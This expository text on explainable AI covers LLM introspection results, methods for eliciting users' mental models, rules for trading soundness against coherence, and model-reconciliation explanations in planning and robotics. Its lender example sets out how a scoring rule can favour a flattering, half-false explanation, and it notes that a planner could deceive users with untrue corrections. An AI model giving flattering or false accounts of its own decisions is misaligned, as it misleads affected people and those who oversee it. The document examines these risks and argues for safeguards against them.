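In one line of research, the experimenters do know what drives the decisions. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to each option's attributes. In a separate conversation, the models then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The random weights make this a strong test of soundness, since a model that merely described what a sensible person would care about would usually be wrong.

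*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review of such studies, reports the correlations between stated and actual weights.

| What the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, guessed by models without the training | .10 | −.01 |
| Random weights, after learning to choose by them | .54 | .50 |
| Random weights, after practice in accurate reporting | .74 | .75 |
| The models' own weights, before practice | .46 | .40 |
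| The models' own weights, after practice | .71 | .70 |

The first row shows that common sense was almost no help in guessing the random weights, so the trained models had some real information about themselves. Practice in reporting made them more accurate, including on kinds of decision they had not practised. In the test of their own weights, the models made judgments such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. Common sense could have helped more here, because those weights probably resemble what people would expect.

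The reports are still far from exact, since a correlation of .75 leaves about 44% of the variation in the real weights unexplained. Other studies, including *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), have found no such ability in other areas. That paper also notes that earlier positive results depended on special training.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a model may also report its preferences accurately by recalling a fact stored during training, without observing its decisions as it makes them. A user who only wants to know which attributes matter may not care whether the report comes from recall or observation. But if accurate reports depend on stored facts, a model could describe its preferences correctly and still be wrong about how it added 36 and 59.

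## Using the user's beliefs without giving up soundness

A language model can pick up a user's beliefs from her emails even if nobody designed it to. A designer who wants to use those beliefs deliberately has to decide how to find out what they are, how to record them, and what the system should do when one is wrong.

### Finding out what a user believes

Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, sort the available methods into four families. Researchers can question people in interviews or questionnaires. They can let people talk, for example by thinking aloud while they use a system or by teaching someone else how it works. They can test people, for example by asking them to predict what the system will do. They can also ask people to draw the system or sort cards about it.

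Asking the loan applicant to describe in her own words how she thinks the lender decides would show which factors come to mind, but she might leave out a belief she takes for granted. A prediction test can uncover that belief if the cases are well chosen. Asking her about someone in her own district with three loans reveals little, because she would expect a refusal whether she thought the loans or the district mattered. Her predictions for someone in her district with one loan and someone in a wealthy district with three would help distinguish the two beliefs. A what-if question such as "Would the lender have accepted you at a different address?" can test her beliefs about her own case.

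These methods may give different answers for the same person. The applicant might say that the lender ignores addresses, then predict refusals for everyone in poor districts. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the kind of system and the habits of their community than on theory. They warn that each method rests on a different assumption about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. In some of the studies, researchers assumed that people understand AI systems by analogy, or as if the systems were human. A user who thinks of the lender's system as a suspicious bank clerk may not have a list of rules in mind that a computer could copy.

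To use what it learns, the system needs a record that a program can compare with an explanation. The simplest record is a list of statements, such as "the lender ignores addresses", each with a date, a source and a note of how sure the user seemed. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way for a robot and a person to correct each other in conversation, with what they share stored as structured facts. Sokol and Flach note that a system can gather such information during a conversation, or designers can build it into the model or its data beforehand.

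The record of the applicant's beliefs may be wrong from the start, because she misunderstood a question or the system inferred too much from one answer. It also goes out of date. If the lender changes its model in June, a belief that was true in May may become false even though she still holds it. Each explanation she accepts also changes her beliefs, so the system has to update the record, but it shouldn't assume that she believed everything it told her.

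Mistaken beliefs can do more damage when an AI agent acts on someone's files. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks that a coding agent can't read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for a version-control program to skip. If the agent can read them, she may send sensitive data to another company without knowing it. Explanations consistent with her belief would leave her at risk.

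### An early study of soundness and completeness

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) measured how explanations affected people's mental models of a music recommender. Their 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs that the program picked for them and read printed sheets explaining the choices. The program chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The soundest sheets showed a sample of those trees. A less sound version showed a single tree that imitated them, and the least sound version showed one rule about one feature, such as loudness. The researchers varied completeness separately, by changing how much of the process the sheets covered.

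After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had recommended it. A final questionnaire asked about the program as a whole. Each participant's score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Soundness | Completeness | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four best scores, and the most trust in the explanations |
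| Medium | Medium | 5 | Most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | 4 | Scores among the worst |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

The best score was 8.4. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and Kulesza and colleagues presented the study as qualitative. Their results suggest that true statements about only a small part of the system help people little. Participants with the soundest sheets also voiced uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 for the others.

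Some people who saw the least sound sheets noticed a problem. One couldn't understand why the program kept coming back to loudness. But those sheets looked suspicious because they were so simple, and users may not notice when an unsound explanation fits their beliefs. Participants also had trouble judging soundness and completeness separately. Their ratings of the two differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, which is a reason not to measure soundness by asking users.

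Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if users don't find full explanations worth reading, designers should reduce soundness and keep completeness. That may be reasonable for song recommendations, but it is harder to defend for a refused loan, because an applicant who hears the wrong reason could spend months paying off a debt that made no difference to the decision.

### Two rules for choosing an explanation

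Suppose the lender's model refused the applicant partly because of her loans but mainly because of her district, while she believes that it looks at debts and ignores addresses. The system has prepared three explanations:

- The technical one lists the district's default rate and her debts as the model's variables record them.
- The plain one says that the lender is cautious in her district and that her three loans also counted.
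- The flattering one says that her loans were the reason and that her address played no part.

One way to choose is to add up the two properties, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on coherence:

score = w × coherence + (1 − w) × soundness

The other option is to set a minimum soundness, discard every explanation below it, and pick the most coherent of the rest. The table uses invented scores.

| Explanation | Soundness | Coherence | Sum with equal weights | Sum with .8 on coherence | Meets a floor of .85 |
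|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | .95 | .40 | .675 | .51 | Yes |
| Plain | .90 | .70 | .80 | .74 | Yes |
| Flattering | .50 | .98 | .74 | .884 | No |

The plain explanation scores higher with equal weights, but the flattering one scores higher when coherence has a weight of .8, even though half of its claims are false. The flattering explanation is .28 higher in coherence and .40 lower in soundness, so it overtakes the plain one, with no warning to the designer, once the weight on coherence passes .40/.68, or about .59.

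The soundness floor excludes the flattering explanation and would do so even if its coherence were 1. The system then picks the plain explanation, which is the more coherent of the remaining two. The disadvantage is that the cut-off is abrupt. The system would reject an explanation with a soundness of .84 and a coherence of .95 in favor of the plain one, even though the shortfall in soundness might be too small to measure. If no explanation meets the floor, the system has to report that it has no reliable one.

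An explanation can pass a floor on soundness and still omit a main reason. The system could drop the false half of the flattering explanation and say only, "Your three loans counted against you." This would pass the floor and score higher on coherence than the plain explanation, but it would leave her false belief about addresses uncorrected. The lender therefore also needs a floor on completeness, to rule out such omissions. The results from Kulesza and colleagues also suggest this, since the people who received their sound but incomplete sheets scored poorly.

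### Justifying and measuring the floor

No calculation shows that .85 is the right floor. The lender would have to justify it, because the lender chose the model and decides what applicants hear. It should base its case on how a wrong explanation would harm applicants, and make that case to a regulator as well as to its own staff, since applicants are harmed by the errors but can't inspect the model. A firm that sells explanation software can report how its method scores, but it doesn't know what applicants will do with the results.

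*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, a 2025 review, distinguishes tests without users, which can cover correctness and completeness, from tests with users, which can cover satisfaction and the accuracy of mental models. Soundness should be tested without users. The lender could compare the explanation's predictions with the model's, but the bail experiment showed that a misleading explanation can pass that test.

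A stronger test changes the factors the explanation cites. If the explanation attributes the decision to three loans, the lender can remove one from the application, run the model again, and check whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. It can do the same with factors the explanation lists as irrelevant. The soundness score is the share of these tests in which the result matches the explanation.

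Such a score is an estimate. If explanations of one type predicted 90 of 100 changes correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%, so the lender can't be confident that this type meets a floor of 85%. With 450 correct out of 500, the interval narrows to between 87% and 93%. A careful lender would require the bottom of the interval to be above the floor.

### When the belief itself is wrong

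Both rules favor explanations that agree with the user's beliefs, even false ones. Sokol and Flach limit this with their own conditions that an explanation should fit the user's mental model only while that model is correct, and that the explainer should fill the gaps in her knowledge when a decision surprises her.

If designers take these conditions seriously, they should measure coherence only against the user's true beliefs. The applicant correctly believes that the lender looks at debts, but she also thinks, wrongly, that it ignores addresses. A good explanation could build on the first belief and correct the second: "Your three loans counted against you, as you might expect. Our model also uses your district, and that mattered more."

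The system has to distinguish the applicant's true beliefs from her false ones, and it can't always do this reliably. The lender can check her beliefs about how the model decides by testing the model. But if she insists that she has only two loans, she may be right and the lender's records wrong.

### Finding the smallest correction

Researchers in AI planning, which develops programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, have turned the idea of filling gaps into an algorithm. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start with two models in the same format: the planner's own and the user's. Each model lists the facts at the start, the goal, and what every action requires, changes and costs. If a plan is the best available in the planner's model but not in the user's, the system looks for the smallest set of corrections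 that would make it the best in both:

minimise |E| such that C(π, M + E) = C*(M + E)

Here M is the user's model, E is the set of corrections, and M + E is her model after she accepts them. C(π, M + E) is the cost of the plan π in that corrected model, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan possible there. The main example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will wonder why it tucks in its arm. The single correction that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it.

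The smallest correction can take more than one fact. For example, a courier's map shows three open routes to a hospital: a bridge (10 minutes), a tunnel (14) and a ring road (18). It also shows a quay road that would take 12 minutes but is closed. Her route planner sends her round the ring road. Its map differs from hers in five ways: the bridge is closed, the tunnel is closed, the quay road has reopened, roadworks on the quay road have raised the journey to 25 minutes, and a car park has moved.

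| What the courier has learned | Fastest route on her corrected map |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Bridge, 10 minutes |
| The bridge is closed | Tunnel, 14 minutes |
| The bridge and tunnel are closed | Ring road, 18 minutes |
| The bridge and tunnel are closed, and the quay road has reopened | Quay road, 12 minutes |
| The bridge and tunnel are closed, and the quay road has reopened but has roadworks | Ring road, 18 minutes |

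The search starts from the courier's map and tries corrections until the ring road is the fastest route. No single correction achieves this, and only one of the ten possible pairs does. The system therefore tells her that the bridge and the tunnel are closed, and leaves out the car park because she doesn't need to know about it.

This explanation can fail later. If a colleague mentions that the quay road has reopened, the courier will think that the road takes 12 minutes and that the planner made a mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second type, the monotonic explanation, which stays valid whatever other corrections the user learns. Here it would add the roadworks, making three corrections. The shorter explanation is enough for a single trip, but the longer one is better for a courier who works with the planner every day.

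In tests on a block-stacking problem with ten differences between the two models, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the smallest explanation needed only two or three corrections. On one problem, finding the smallest explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Several explanations may also tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that users value some corrections more than others even when the corrections are equivalent in theory, so a designer would need a criterion besides size. Recency could serve only as a tie-breaker.

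Every correction must agree with the planner's own model. Without this requirement, Chakraborti and colleagues note, the planner could give explanations that it has marked as untrue and so deceive the user. Their method therefore resembles the floor rule with the floor set as high as possible. It allows only sound corrections, and among those it changes as few of the user's beliefs as it can. But the corrections are only as accurate as the planner's information. If the bridge reopened this morning and nobody updated the planner, it will mislead the courier even though it follows the rules.

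### Tests with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a follow-up paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used a mock search and rescue operation in which rubble had blocked some of the paths on a commander's map.

In the first study, 22 participants took the role of the robot and marked up a teammate's faulty map to explain 12 plans. Most of those with no limit on length reported every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked for as little information as necessary, most participants chose the smallest set of corrections that made the plan optimal, as the algorithm does. Participants were more confident that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added comparisons with other routes, which the algorithm leaves out.

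In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and earned points for judging correctly whether the robot's plan was the best. They lost 5 points for asking for an explanation and 20 for a wrong answer. Those who asked usually reached the right conclusion, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

These results show that people can use such corrections, but they give little evidence about stubborn beliefs. The researchers had told participants that their map might differ from the robot's, so nobody had a reason to defend it. The system also knew exactly what each participant's map showed. The accuracy figures cover only people who asked for an explanation, so they don't show how much the explanations improved accuracy.

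The robot could instead avoid the need for an explanation by following a plan that looks best on the commander's map. In the second study, such plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plans, although the averages come from different sets of problems. Even with these plans, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Changing the behaviour to suit the user's beliefs keeps an explanation honest, but the robot then carries out a worse plan.

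### Working without a full record of beliefs

Real systems rarely have a complete model of the user's beliefs. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a 2018 method that looks for an explanation that works for every model the user might plausibly hold. If it's unclear whether the courier has heard about the bridge, the planner can mention both closures, at worst telling her something she already knows.

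The system can also use the user's question to identify what she is missing. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a user's question about an alternative into an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the courier asks "Why not the tunnel?", the planner can look for a route that uses the tunnel and report that there isn't one, without needing a stored record of her map.

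*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to infer the missing belief. The robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it can't pick up a greenish cup, the language model searches the robot's records to check, in order, whether they include that kind of object, whether the action is already available, whether the robot has located the object, and whether something else is blocking the action. It uses the first mismatch it finds as the explanation.

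The user can then object. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the system changes its record. If the robot hasn't located an object, it first searches its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

Besch and colleagues tested this on 40 short episodes, running each three times. The explanations were correct in 100% of runs where the robot had failed to locate an object and in 78.8% of runs where an action had an unmet requirement. The second figure rose to 92.4% when the researchers gave the language model a glossary of unusual names, such as a product name the robot used for a kitchen cabinet. They have not yet run a user study, so it is not known whether people understand and accept the explanations.

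Letting users overwrite the system's record makes sense for a drawer they can see, but it would make less sense for the lender. The applicant can correct the number of loans on file, ideally with a document, but she has no special knowledge of whether the model used her district. Letting her objection change the system's account of its own decision would be another way to produce a coherent but unsound explanation.

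Two-way correction also needs a test of whether the user ends up with a more accurate picture. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) contains a proposal to measure edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the person's final model into the true one. On the courier's map, the distance would fall from five to three after the shorter explanation. The proposal covers only cases where each side's information is correct but incomplete, so it leaves out the harder problem of false beliefs.

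### When users reject a correction

One objection is that people may not accept corrections. Kulesza and colleagues cite Tullio and colleagues' field study of a program that predicted whether office workers were available. Even when users saw evidence against their mental model of the program, they often tried to fit the evidence into that model. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that systems should help people form a correct model as early as possible, before they settle on a wrong one.

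Their own study shows how persistent a wrong assumption can be. Every participant believed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of a singer's voice, although one of the sheets listed everything it used. One participant had read that sheet several times before she asked whether the program took lyrics into account. The researcher refused to answer, so she read the sheet again and decided that the program probably didn't. The correction worked only once she had a question that it answered.

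Participants consulted the sheets about particular songs and artists far more than the general ones, which is a reason to place a correction next to the decision it concerns instead of in a general description of the system. But half of those who referred to the process overview described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues suggest starting with the concrete case and letting users open the general account when they want it.

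*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* supports this kind of layering. Participants who could open a detailed explanation step by step took in much more than those who saw a summary, but reported a similar mental load. Participants who got the same detail all at once did not give consistently better critiques than those who saw only a summary. People preferred summaries because they felt comfortable, but that did not make the summaries adequate. The study was about explanations of a system's training data, so it shows how to make a correction easier to absorb, but not whether someone who disagrees will come to believe it.

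To change her mind, the applicant needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the lender. In the earlier example, the lender's true statement alone didn't persuade her, but news of an accepted neighbour did. The courier, too, can see the barrier across the bridge for herself. In Chakraborti and colleagues' first study, some participants similarly left out corrections that a teammate could work out by watching the robot succeed.

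A lender could offer the applicant a what-if form connected to the actual model. She could keep her three loans, change only her address, and see the refusal turn into an acceptance. An independent auditor would have to confirm that the form uses the same model that makes the real decisions, because a lender could otherwise build a form that supports any explanation it has given. If she still disagrees, the lender should keep the sound explanation and investigate her objection, since the mistake may be in the lender's records.
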